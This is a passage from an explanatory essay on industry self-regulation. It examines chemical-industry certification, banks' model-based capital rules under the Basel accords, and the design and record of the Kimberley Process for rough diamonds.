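In 2002 the American association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require third-party certification. Members had to obtain it from 2005 and renew it every three years. Criticism from researchers may have contributed to the change. King later wrote that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). When Lenox presented further findings in 2002, a spokesman for the programme replied that the industry had already replaced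 the old codes with a modern management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

If the lack of outside checks was the main fault, certification should have made a visible difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. It found no statistically discernible effect across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. An unpublished 2013 version had suggested that pollution fell after certification, but the published article does not support this. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found a similar result for accidents at 1,136 facilities, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest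 improvement.

The codes themselves may explain why certification changed so little. According to Dow's *Responsible Care*, auditors certify a company's management system, so a company with excellent procedures for setting and reviewing goals can pass even if its goals are modest. The council had also recognised by 2002 that American law had caught up with the programme's requirements. Checking compliance more carefully does not make rules more demanding when they require little beyond the law. Certifiers may also have been lenient because of the usual conflict of interest in third-party audits, which later experiments on who pays the auditor examined.

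Self-regulation seems to have worked better in the American nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox describe how the institute twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A bad assessment could therefore lead the regulator to close a plant. Other industries may find the arrangement hard to copy, because the nuclear operators were few and faced little competition.

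### How a bank's model sets its capital

Regulators also oversaw banks' self-assessments. Bank capital is money from shareholders, including retained profits, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international capital standards, which take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

The first Basel accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Nearly all loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital. A bank could replace a safe company loan with a risky one at a higher interest rate and hold no extra capital. This gave regulators a good reason to want a measure more sensitive to risk, apart from what the banks asked for.

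Basel II offered one by letting a bank use its own models, if its supervisor approved them. The model estimates how likely a borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would then lose. A formula in the accord converts these estimates into a risk weight, and

capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan.

At a modelled weight of 40%, the loan of 100 needs capital of only 3.2. The capital of 8 that once supported a loan of 100 can now support loans of 250. Banks generally regard capital as more expensive than borrowed money, so they benefit from a low estimate of risk.

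Small errors in the estimated chance of default can greatly change how much capital a bank must hold. For a company loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% after a default, the formula gives a risk weight of about 40% if the yearly chance of default is estimated at 0.17%. This leaves aside a 6% uplift that Basel II applied to all modelled loans. If the true chance is half a percentage point higher, at 0.67%, the weight should be about 79% and the capital 6.3 per 100 lent, so the bank would hold roughly half of what the rules intended. The same error matters less for riskier borrowers, since raising the chance of default from 1.5% to 2% increases the capital only from 8.4 to 9.2.

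### Predicted and actual defaults

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) examined data on individual loans to see how German banks used this freedom. Their 2016 working paper found that banks' estimates were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. With an error of that size, a bank that expected 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers would have 15 to 20.

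Banks that modeled risk honestly could also have underestimated defaults in the financial crisis, because borrowers default more often in a recession than past data would suggest. But Behn and colleagues found that underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it, which a recession alone doesn't explain. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based rules, even though they assigned those loans lower risk weights. This suggests that lending officers knew about risks that the regulatory estimates left out.

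The results do not establish that anyone falsified a model. A bank has to make many choices about data and methods, and it can reach a low estimate of its risk by settling each doubtful one in the way that requires less capital. A supervisor who reviews the choices one at a time may find nothing to reject, because each is defensible. Approval by a public authority was a stronger safeguard than anything in Responsible Care, but the bank still knew far more about its borrowers than its supervisor did.

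Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. Small banks that couldn't justify the cost of building models kept the standard weights, so they needed more capital than large banks to make the same loan. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

### Did banks capture the Basel Committee?

The political scientist Ranjit Lall thinks the banks designed this advantage for themselves. In a 2011 chapter, he attributed the failure of Basel II to regulatory capture and argued that large international banks had manipulated its provisions at the expense of smaller competitors and financial stability. In *From failure to failure* (2012), he extended the criticism to Basel III, the Committee's response to the financial crisis, and judged that it had fallen far short of its creators' aims. In *Ensuring Equitable Reform in Global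 Financial Governance*, he wrote that the Committee weakened its proposals in successive rounds of negotiation between 2009 and 2011, and that large international banks were again the main beneficiaries.

Kevin Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied lobbying of the same committee and found less influence than such accounts claim. Banks had extensive access to the regulators but did not reliably get what they wanted.

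The large banks' gains fit Lall's argument, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard they do not prove it. Supervisors had their own reasons for wanting rules that were more sensitive to risk, and they might have chosen models without pressure. The successive weakening of Basel III is stronger evidence, though some of the banks' objections may have persuaded regulators because they were right.

*The political economy of financial regulation* uses evidence that was not available to either writer in 2012, combining leaked voting records from the Committee with regulators' public speeches. It compares regulators' positions on the Basel II and III proposals with those of banks. If a country's leading bank opposed a proposal, the probability that its regulator also opposed it rose by 30%. The link was particularly strong when the proposal would hit that bank disproportionately hard.

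A regulator might side with a big domestic bank out of concern for the national economy, since a bank that needs more capital may lend less. That would be a problem for the agreement, but not capture in the strict sense. However, the study also found that the effect came mainly from regulators who had worked at large banks. This supports Lall's side of the argument, because concern for the economy should affect other regulators too. It does not contradict Young's main point, because a tendency for regulators to agree with their national banks is much weaker than industry control of the Committee. The best reading is that large banks influenced some rules and lost on others.

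### A floor under the models

In December 2017 the Committee agreed to limit how much a bank could reduce its capital requirement by using a model. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If a bank holds only loans with a standard weight of 100% and a modelled weight of 40%, the floor raises the capital it needs for each loan of 100 from 3.2 to 5.8.

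The floor works even if nobody detects the error in a model. However, it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose low estimates are accurate, and that bank then has less reason to prefer safe borrowers. Because the floor applies to the bank's whole portfolio, the bank can still use optimistic estimates for some loans. Suppose half of its loans have a modelled weight of 40% and the other half 110%, while the standard weight is 100%. The average is 75%, so the floor has no effect, and the loans in the first half still need only 3.2 of capital each.

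National authorities have been slow to adopt it. The European Union's schedule sets the floor at 55% for 2026 and raises it to 72.5% only in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans. Britain plans to begin in January 2027. Canada moved faster, but in February 2025 its regulator halted the increases at 67.5% until further notice, citing uncertainty about when other countries would act. American regulators proposed their version of the 2017 package in 2023, then decided to redraft it after large banks campaigned against it. The Basel Committee can publish assessments of countries that fall behind but cannot penalise them. Each delay also gives banks in other countries an argument for asking their own governments to wait.

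## How the Kimberley Process was designed, 1998 to 2003

Like the Basel accords, the Kimberley Process takes effect only through national law. Its government certificates cover only rough diamonds, and the industry set up its own system for cut stones.

### From Angola to Kimberley

From 1992 the rebel movement UNITA controlled most of Angola's diamond production. *A Rough Trade*, a Global Witness report published in December 1998, put UNITA's diamond revenue since 1992 at $3.7 billion. The UN Security Council had banned the purchase of UNITA's diamonds that summer, but they still reached Antwerp, some through neighbouring countries whose exports needed no effective proof of origin.

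Much of the report concerned De Beers, the South African-British company that sorted, valued and sold about 80% of the world's diamonds. De Beers supported prices partly by buying stones on the open market. According to a Human Rights Watch report that Global Witness quoted, it admitted spending $500 million on legal and illegal Angolan diamonds in 1992. In October 1997 its executive director, Gary Ralfe, acknowledged that UNITA was responsible for most of Angola's recent production. In the same remarks, which Global Policy Forum reproduces, he said an essential job of De Beers was to keep diamonds from threatening the overall price structure.

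Global Witness wanted every traded diamond to carry a certificate of origin. It also urged the main trading countries to refuse imports unless there was proof that the stones had not come from combatants.

In 1999 De Beers stopped buying Angolan diamonds, except from one mine where it had a contract. A UN panel heard substantial anecdotal evidence that this made UNITA's diamonds harder to sell and lowered their price. The panel reported in March 2000, in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), which became known as the Fowler Report after the Canadian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee. The panel was much harsher about Antwerp, which handled nearly 80% of the world's trade in rough diamonds. It found that dealers there did not have to register, and that the industry had neither exposed nor punished traders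 it knew were buying from UNITA.

The panel attributed Antwerp's lax rules largely to fear that stricter ones would drive traders to other cities. It therefore recommended checks in India, Israel, Britain and the United States as well, and a conference of experts to design controls from the mine to the diamond exchanges.

Southern African diamond producers met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, and the Kimberley Process' *KP Basics* dates the scheme from that meeting. Two months later, associations of diamond exchanges and manufacturers founded the World Diamond Council to represent the industry. In December, the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea of an international certificate. Governments, firms and campaigners then negotiated for two years. Ministers adopted the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it began in January 2003.

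### What the industry feared, and what De Beers stood to gain

Experts can sometimes identify the source of an unmixed parcel of rough diamonds, but nobody can do so reliably once the stones are mixed or polished. *International Trade* (2002), a report by the US General Accounting Office, valued the polished diamonds in a year's jewellery sales at about $13.7 billion. A consumer boycott would have hurt those sales wherever the stones came from. A ban on imports without proof of origin would have been nearly as indiscriminate, since many honest dealers had no such proof.

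Campaigners had held back from attacking diamond sales, partly because they did not want to hurt Botswana, where diamonds brought in more than a third of national income. The industry knew this restraint might not last. In November 2001 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against uncertified diamonds, but it stalled in the Senate. *GAO Condemns Weak Kimberley Provisions* (2002), an article in Other Facets, a newsletter published by campaign groups, reports that the head of an American diamond trade association warned an audience at a jewellery show that campaigners might lash out in "sheer frustration" if the bill kept faltering.

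The World Diamond Council commissioned a law firm to draft model legislation for governments, according to Global Policy Forum. The industry was asking for a law, so this was not pre-emption in the usual sense, but by offering the first draft it could influence how strict the law would be.

De Beers had a commercial reason to want rebel diamonds off the market. While UNITA was selling them, De Beers had to buy the stones or risk lower prices. After De Beers stopped buying in 1999, less scrupulous dealers could still buy them at a discount. A rule that bound every trader would remove those dealers' advantage and protect the price of De Beers's own stones.

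Two US congressmen, Tony Hall and Frank Wolf, warned that De Beers might also use the talks to improve its image, win concessions from the Justice Department or increase its market share. The company had been in antitrust trouble in the United States for more than 50 years and faced a criminal indictment. Their warning shows only that De Beers had something to gain.

### How many diamonds paid for wars

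De Beers also supplied the most widely quoted estimate of the trade in conflict diamonds. Its director of diamond buying calculated that they made up 3.7% of world production in 1999. Ian Smillie, who negotiated for Partnership Africa Canada, one of the campaign groups at the talks, breaks the figure down in *The Kimberley Process* (2002) into $150 million from Angola, $70 million from Sierra Leone and $35 million from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, out of a world total of $6.8 billion.

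A UN report estimated UNITA's smuggling that year at $300 million or more, and using that number for Angola raises the share to about 6%. Smillie adds that in 1996 and 1997 UNITA alone exported as much as $700 million a year, or a tenth of world production. The GAO found estimates from 3 to 15%, though some industry experts thought the highest ones included ordinary smuggling. None of these figures is precise, because most rest on guesses about how much rebel-held mines could produce. But De Beers's estimate was near the bottom of the range, and it covered a year when UNITA was already selling less.

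The choice of year also matters for judging the scheme. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, the two largest sources in De Beers's estimate, both ended in 2002, so the share of conflict diamonds would have fallen sharply by 2003 even without certification.

### From the mine to the cutter

The Kimberley Process scheme makes each participating government responsible for internal controls to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports. It only recommends the details, such as licensing diamond diggers and making dealers keep records of their purchases for five years (Kimberley Process 2017, which includes later amendments).

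The GAO criticised this choice because industry experts considered the journey from mine to first export a high-risk stage. The Fowler Report had shown that licensed buyers in Angola relied on subcontractors who worked on commission and had no reason to ask where a stone came from. By the time the diamonds reached the capital, nobody could tell which ones came from rebel areas, and officials exported them all with genuine certificates of origin.

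Our dealer takes the parcel to the government's export office. Officials issue a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate showing the weight, value, exporter, importer and country of origin, and the stones travel in a tamper-resistant container. The 2002 text only encouraged officials to ask the exporter to declare that the parcel contained no conflict diamonds. Members made this declaration compulsory from 2015, but it is still the exporter's statement about their own goods.

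When the parcel reaches Antwerp, the Belgian authorities must check that it has a valid certificate. They then confirm its arrival to Sierra Leone, giving the certificate number, the weight and the number of parcels. If a smuggler had forged the certificate, the confirmation would go to an office with no record of issuing it. The text recommends, but does not require, that officials open the container and compare the stones with the paperwork.

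Governments also agreed to publish trade statistics every quarter and production figures twice a year. These figures can expose smuggling that individual certificates don't show. In 2000, before the scheme existed, Liberia mined diamonds worth an estimated $27 million, while other countries recorded importing $102 million worth from Liberia. Such a gap can be a sign of smuggling, though the GAO notes that stockpiles, sales on consignment and differences in valuation can also cause one.

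Members may trade rough diamonds only with other members, so a smuggler can't legally avoid these checks by going through a country outside the scheme. This gave countries a strong financial reason to join the Kimberley Process, and joining was easy. Smillie complained that the United Arab Emirates could join simply by declaring itself willing and able to meet the requirements, unless the full membership decided otherwise. The Emirates mined no diamonds, yet Belgium's diamond imports from there rose from $4.2 million in 1998 to $149.5 million in 2001.

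In Antwerp, a trader may mix 500 carats of rough diamonds with stones from Angola and Russia, then sell the mixed parcel to a cutter in India. The parcel needs a new certificate, but the certificate does not have to name the countries of origin. Parcels changed hands so often that world exports of rough diamonds were worth three times as much as mine production.

### Where the certificate stops

Government certification ends once a diamond is polished. The scheme covers only diamonds that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the first rough shaping). About nine in ten of the world's diamonds went through Indian workshops, and the polished stones those workshops sent to jewellers needed no Kimberley certificate.

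From that point the buyer depends on the World Diamond Council's System of Warranties, which also applies to rough stones sold within a country. Each seller states on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources that do not fund conflict. The seller may base this guarantee on personal knowledge or the supplier's written guarantee. A jeweller in New York relies on a wholesaler, who relies on the cutter, who relies on the dealer in Antwerp. If the dealer lied, everyone after him can repeat the false guarantee in good faith.

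Companies must keep the warranties they receive and issue, and their own auditors compare the two sets each year. This might catch a firm that sold more warranted diamonds than it had bought, but not one whose supplier gave it a false warranty, because the records would match. The system therefore comes close to self-certification of the stones' origin. The industry also controls the penalties, such as expulsion from a trade association.

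The system of warranties is the weak point in the scheme that most clearly came from firms, because the industry proposed it. At a meeting in Moscow in July 2001, governments welcomed it as an integral part of the scheme and hoped to give the warranties legal backing "wherever possible". The final text describes the system as voluntary. Campaigners approved of the idea but wanted governments to regulate and monitor it, and Smillie pointed out that the World Diamond Council did not represent every company in the trade.

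### A definition limited to rebels

The scheme defines conflict diamonds, with reference to UN resolutions, as rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use "to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments". Kimberley Process' *About KP* still gave this definition in 2026, after several attempts to widen it. It leaves out

- violence by a government's own soldiers or police,
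- violence by private guards, or by criminal gangs that have no quarrel with the government,
- forced labour, child labour and environmental damage at mines, and
- theft, tax evasion and money laundering, although Smillie estimated that illicit diamonds of all kinds made up as much as 20% of the trade.

The definition's reference to UN resolutions narrowed it further. The Security Council had imposed no sanctions on rebel diamonds from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so Smillie concluded that the scheme did not technically cover them. One rebel movement there licensed dealers and recorded exports of $7.6 million in 2001. On Smillie's reading, the definition excluded stones that De Beers had counted in its own estimate of conflict diamonds.

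Negotiators had considered a broader definition of conflict diamonds. An undated Kimberley Process working document, which the South African government published with the Moscow communiqué, also included diamonds that anyone obtained through coercion or military means, or the threat of them. Those words could have covered soldiers who seized a diamond field and forced people to dig. The final text returned to something close to the General Assembly's definition of December 2000, which mentioned only rebels. The GAO reported in 2002 that some participants still disagreed about the definition, but neither its report nor the working document shows who had the broader wording removed. The World Diamond Council had praised the General Assembly's resolution, so it was presumably content with the narrow version. Governments had their own obvious interest in a definition that could not apply to their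 armies.

### Decisions by consensus

IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) calls the scheme legally binding in about 80 countries because those countries have passed laws to carry it out. The European Union adopted a regulation in December 2002, and the United States passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act in 2003. But the international text mostly lists what governments "should" do, and no court or inspectorate enforces it.

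Governments make all decisions by consensus, including any change to the definition of conflict diamonds. If they cannot agree, the chair holds consultations, but the text does not provide for a vote. Companies and campaign groups attend as observers and cannot formally block a decision, although a company can still block one if a single sympathetic government objects on its behalf.

The working document had also required consensus on matters of substance, except when a majority of members believed that a country had not fixed serious faults in its controls. In that case, any member could stop recognising the country's certificates, and its exporters would have lost customers without the country's consent. The final text replaced this exception with "dialogue" through the chair, and asked everyone involved to keep compliance problems strictly confidential.

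Inspection was the most bitterly contested issue. Campaigners wanted regular, independent monitoring of every country. The text that governments accepted allowed members to send a review mission where there were credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only if the country concerned agreed to the visit, its timing, and the team's size and composition. Members added regular peer reviews after the launch, but these were also voluntary.

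Other Facets names Russia, China and Israel among the governments that actively supported the weak version, and reports that no government spoke up for anything stronger at the November 2001 meeting. By contrast, the trade associations that founded the World Diamond Council had declared in July 2000 that monitoring was "key to the whole process". They risked little by saying so and could leave the objections to governments, but the recorded opposition came from states.

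Those states cited sovereignty, commercial confidentiality and cost. Smillie replied that auditors routinely examine companies without publishing their secrets, and that joining the scheme was voluntary. On cost, he claimed that a 0.1% levy on transfers of rough diamonds would raise more than $79 million a year. This looks too high, because world exports were worth roughly $24 billion by the GAO's figures, and a 0.1% levy on them would have raised about $24 million. That would still have exceeded the cost of a new aviation security programme that Smillie used for comparison.

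Negotiators dropped the planned secretariat for similar reasons. The working document had provided for a permanent one, with a budget and staff to collect and analyse statistics. Other Facets reports that many governments, "especially Russia and the US", refused to discuss the details because they worried about the secretariat's cost and authority. The final text left administrative support to a later meeting. The Kimberley Process's *Find answers to the big challenges we face* says the Process has no permanent offices or staff and depends on its members' contributions.

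The loss of these stricter clauses would be evidence of capture only if firms had objected to them. The campaigners at the talks had good reason to expose such objections, but they mostly blamed governments for the loss of the clauses on monitoring and the secretariat. Firms may have lobbied those governments in private. Government and industry objections are also hard to separate in countries such as Russia and Angola, where the state had its own diamond company. On the available record, the Kimberley Process was weak by design, and only the voluntary warranties can be traced to the industry with much confidence.

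The GAO warned that the scheme risked creating "the appearance of control" while conflict diamonds continued to enter the trade, and it urged the State Department to seek better safeguards. The department agreed that the scheme needed improvement but did not think it could be improved before the launch. After that, every member, including those with faulty controls, would have to agree to any change in the scheme's text.

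## The Kimberley Process in operation and Global Witness's withdrawal, 2003 to 2011

In July 2004, eighteen months after the scheme began, the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo for exporting far more diamonds than it could have mined. Campaigners hoped the decision would set a precedent. Members then argued for seven years over diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and Global Witness left the scheme in December 2011.

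### The Republic of Congo

The Republic of Congo, a smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 on the basis of its new regulations. Global Witness (2004) pointed out that nobody had assessed whether officials enforced them. The country mined about 50,000 carats a year but exported between four and five million, according to Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004).

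Abbey Chikane, chairman of the South African Diamond Board, led a review mission to the Republic of Congo in mid-2004 with the government's consent. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reported the team's confidential findings that almost all the diamonds the country exported had come from neighbouring countries, and that officials sent them through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid stricter checks in Antwerp. In Switzerland, officials declared gem-quality stones at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the market average was $75.90.

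On 9 July Canada, which chaired the scheme that year, removed the Republic of Congo from the list of members, which barred other members from trading rough diamonds with it. The Congolese government called the decision arbitrary but soon halted all diamond exports and promised to clean up the trade (Golan 2004, *RoC Bows to Kimberly Ruling, Halts Diamond Exports*). Members readmitted the country after it convinced experts that it had tightened its controls (Diamond World, *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*).

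The penalty did not stop countries outside the scheme from trading with each other. The scheme had suspended Lebanon a few months before Congo, and Global Witness (2005) found customs records showing that Lebanon had imported Congolese diamonds worth $156 million.

Congo was an unusually easy case. Its diamond exports were about 100 times its estimated production, it let the reviewers in, and it had almost no mines to protect. Canada, as chair, was also willing to act, although the scheme had no formal procedure for suspending a member. The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* warned at the time that future chairs might be less aggressive.

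### Peer reviews and outside investigators

Members agreed on voluntary peer reviews in October 2003. Each team had three people from governments, one from industry and one from a campaign group. By October 2006 teams had made more than 30 visits, but outsiders were still finding the worst breaches.

In May 2005 Partnership Africa Canada published evidence of fraud in Brazil's certification. The Brazilian government denied the fraud and denounced the group at the scheme's annual meeting that year. Three months later Brazilian police arrested several people in the trade, including the author of the government's rebuttal. Brazil then reviewed the 147 certificates it had issued and found that 49 were fraudulent. According to Partnership Africa Canada's *Killing Kimberley?* (2006), the Kimberley Process took no action for more than a year after the first report, until a review team visited in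 June 2006.

The quality of the reviews also varied. Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security Annual Review 2009* (2009) describes a nine-member team that went to Guinea in 2008 and spent less than two hours outside the capital. The team's report was still unfinished almost 11 months later.

The scheme brought some trade into the open. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from less than $2 million in 2000 to $142 million in 2005. The end of the war accounts for part of that increase, but officials could now compare Sierra Leone's records with its customers' records. In 2005 Sierra Leone reported exporting $133.4 million of diamonds to the European Community, which recorded importing the same amount.

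### Côte d'Ivoire

Côte d'Ivoire's diamonds clearly fell within the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, because a rebel movement, the Forces Nouvelles, held the northern mining areas. The government had stopped all official exports before the scheme began, and the UN Security Council banned them in December 2005. Any Ivorian stone on the world market was therefore illegal, and neighbouring members had to keep Ivorian stones out of the parcels they certified.

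UN experts and Kimberley Process specialists inspected the mines together in April 2006. At Bobi they found a camp for at least 50 rebel soldiers near a large pit that workers had dug with shovels and picks. The rebels' leader said his movement did not benefit directly from diamonds, but to the inspectors the site looked like a military operation. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Experts* (2006) estimated the country's output at 114,515 to 213,545 carats a year, worth $9.2 million to $23.5 million at pre-war prices of $80 to $110 a carat. Even the higher figure was only about 0.2% of the value of world production, but it was a substantial sum for a rebel army.

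The diamonds left Côte d'Ivoire through Ghana and Mali. Two Belgian brokers who had specialised in Ivorian stones had moved their buying offices to Ghana in 2003, and the Belgian authorities were investigating them. The experts thought Ghana lacked credible controls. A Kimberley Process team had visited Ghana in December 2005, but eight months later its report was still a draft.

At the November 2006 plenary in Gaborone, Botswana, members finally took a firm line with Ghana, giving it three months to tighten its controls and barring it from exporting diamonds that outside experts had not checked. Foreign experts examined every shipment in the first half of 2007 and found no conflict diamonds, according to Other Facets' *Venezuela Shames Kimberley* (2008). The smugglers may have changed their route, or Ghana may have mattered less than the UN experts had believed. A new United Nations report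 (2007) contained no specific evidence of breaches but said smuggling rings were probably still using both Ghana and Mali.

Digging continued in the north, where another joint mission in April 2008 estimated that between 5,000 and 20,000 people were mining. The Security Council lifted its ban only in 2014, after the Kimberley Process recognised that Côte d'Ivoire met its minimum requirements, as Associated Press' *UN lifts ban on diamond imports from Ivory Coast* (2014) notes. Global Witness was right that the scheme had not stopped the trade. But members could only tighten controls in neighbouring countries and trading centres, because the Ivorian government did not control the mines.

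### Venezuela

Venezuela had no rebel army selling diamonds, but as a member it had to certify its exports, publish statistics and report every year. It stopped sending statistics after the first quarter of 2005. Other Facets' *Diamond Controls in Venezuela* (2006) reported that the country produced an estimated 150,000 carats a year and had officially exported none since January 2005. In its first four years as a member, it declared exports of 33,000 carats, about a twentieth of four years' production at that rate. Partnership Africa Canada's investigators watched miners at work and traced the smuggling route through Brazil to Guyana.

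Kimberley Process committees wrote to Venezuela's government for two years without a reply. At the Gaborone meeting, members voted for a review visit as soon as possible, but they could not send a team without Venezuela's permission. The European Commission, which took the chair in 2007, told Partnership Africa Canada that it should not have published its findings. When a Venezuelan vice-minister finally attended a meeting in June 2007, he said his country had produced no diamonds for more than a year. He refused a review, saying it would infringe Venezuela's sovereignty, and the chair praised the country's renewed commitment. In November he agreed to a visit, but his government then stopped answering, and the visit planned for May 2008 did not take place.

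A Kimberley Process team did visit Venezuela later in 2008. The Venezuelan government chose its members and its itinerary, barred campaign groups, and kept the team away from mining areas and border towns. Members of the scheme then let Venezuela stay in on the understanding that it would suspend its diamond trade until it had regained control of the industry. The suspension did not hinder smugglers, because they had not been using certificates. Partnership Africa Canada sent investigators back in May 2009 and found people still mining and smuggling openly.

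Some members thought Venezuela deserved more patience than Ghana because its smuggled stones were unlikely to pay for a war. Smillie replied that the same was true of Russian and Canadian diamonds, and that the system was "only as strong as its weakest link". His argument is persuasive, since a smuggler who can get false papers for Venezuelan stones can probably get them for stones from a war zone.

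### The killings at Marange

The discovery of diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, in June 2006 drew an estimated 30,000 unlicensed diggers that year. The police took control of the fields and made the disorder worse. Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* describes police squads that beat, tortured and killed miners, and quotes an officer whose superiors had told him to "shoot on sight".

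The army took over in October 2008, in an operation called Hakudzokwi, or "No Return". Villagers said soldiers had fired assault rifles indiscriminately and without warning. According to Human Rights Watch (2009), the army killed more than 200 civilians in three weeks, then stayed to run the mining and smuggling, forcing adults and children to dig. Zimbabwe's mining minister called the accounts of killings fabrications. His deputy repeated the denial to other members in November 2009, but The Zimbabwean reported that the deputy's own party had called his comments inaccurate.

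The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers only rebels and their allies, so the killings did not bring Zimbabwe's stones under it. The Mail & Guardian reported Zimbabwe's argument that its stones could not be classified as conflict diamonds because there was no armed conflict. Human Rights Watch asked members to read the definition as including serious abuses by governments, but they never agreed.

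Zimbabwe still had to account for its diamonds and keep smugglers out of the mines. A review mission visited from 30 June to 4 July 2009 to check whether it was doing so. Members of the team saw three soldiers overseeing illegal miners washing gravel for diamonds. The team also heard first-hand accounts of killings and testimony about rape. Its interim report, quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Watchdog slams abuse at Zim diamond mines* (2009), condemned "unacceptable and horrific violence against civilians by authorities".

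The team's final report put the missing diamonds at 205,845 carats for 2007, or 30% of national production, and 470,084 carats for 2008, or 59% (Golan 2009, *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*). The 2008 figure matches the difference between production and official exports, so some of those diamonds could have been unsold stock. But the team concluded that parts of the government were directly involved in removing diamonds from Marange, and it held the state itself responsible for the smuggling.

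The team recommended that Zimbabwe suspend itself from the trade. It also asked the committee that handled membership to consider suspending the country for at least six months. By then members had developed the guidelines allowing suspension that they had promised at Gaborone, but they still needed a consensus to use them.

### The 2009 work plan and its monitor

Members met at Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009. Human Rights Watch's *Kimberley Process* (2009) reports that Israel and Canada pressed for Zimbabwe's suspension, while South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Russia supported Zimbabwe. The Russian delegation said there were "no conflict diamonds in Zimbabwe". Members accepted a work plan instead of suspension.

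The Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision* (2009) acknowledged "credible indications of significant non-compliance" and detailed the plan. Zimbabwe and the Kimberley Process would jointly choose a monitor to examine and certify every shipment from Marange. Zimbabwe would also tighten border controls and commission a forensic audit of its stockpiles.

The plan called for the army to leave in phases, "as investors take occupation and implement security on site", but gave no final date. Global Witness and other campaigners also objected that the plan did not mention the army's abuses or its role in smuggling.

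The monitor was Chikane, who had led the mission to the Republic of Congo. In May 2010 Zimbabwe halted all diamond exports until he approved the stones from Marange. Mines and Communities (2010) reported that he advised against removing the army immediately because illegal diggers might return. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, published that June, found that killings had decreased but soldiers still controlled most of the fields.

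The plan relied on investors to replace the soldiers, and some of those investors had ties to the military. *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* (Campbell, 2011) describes Anjin Investments as a joint Chinese-Zimbabwean government venture with senior Zimbabwean officers among its executives. Even if the army had left on schedule, its officers could have profited from the diamonds. The monitor had no control over who owned the mines, although he could hold back a shipment with false papers.

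### Walk-out and withdrawal

In June 2011 members met in Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country held the chair and had opposed suspending Zimbabwe. The chair cleared two companies to sell diamonds from Zimbabwe's Marange fields. On 23 June a coalition of campaign groups declared a vote of no confidence and walked out. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2011) said the scheme could not hold rule-breakers to account or assure consumers that their diamonds were clean. It also complained that members had stayed silent while Zimbabwe's minister disrespected others at the meeting.

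The coalition boycotted the plenary in November, where members approved exports from Marange. The United States, which had its own sanctions against Zimbabwe, abstained. Decisions required consensus, so an American objection could have blocked the approval. Zimbabwe's supporters had used the same rule to block its suspension.

Global Witness left the Kimberley Process on 5 December 2011. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, said that the approval of diamond exports from Marange, in Zimbabwe, had turned a means of preventing conflict into "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme". She said the scheme had failed three tests, in Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Global Witness also accused it of helping to launder diamonds, because traders could mix stones from abusive mines with clean ones and sell both under valid certificates. A campaigner for the group told JCK, a jewellery trade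 magazine, that the Marange decision had prompted the departure but was only one of its objections. She said the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns" after years of pressing for reform.

Global Witness wanted diamond companies to meet international standards for mineral supply chains, with independent third-party audits and regular public disclosure, and wanted governments to write these standards into law. An importing country could then act against its own companies without needing Zimbabwe or Russia to agree. Such laws could cover abuses by soldiers as well as rebels, and polished stones as well as rough.

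### Smillie and the groups that stayed

Smillie had already left in 2009, after almost a decade working on the scheme. In *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That*, he wrote that he could no longer tolerate "the hypocrisy and inaction on its most glaring problems". He argued that controls in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone were so weak that their governments could not be sure where up to half of their exports came from. He called Global Witness's critique 99% accurate. He disagreed only with its claim that the scheme was outdated, because he thought the problem was still urgent and the scheme was ineffective.

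The rest of the coalition stayed and issued its own demands, including human rights standards, independent monitoring, penalties scaled to the offence, a small secretariat and an end to decisions by consensus. Partnership Africa Canada's research director told JCK that he agreed with every reason Global Witness had given for leaving. He wanted to see what the scheme could achieve in 2012, when the United States would take the chair, but warned that his group's patience was "not unlimited". Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, left in 2017.

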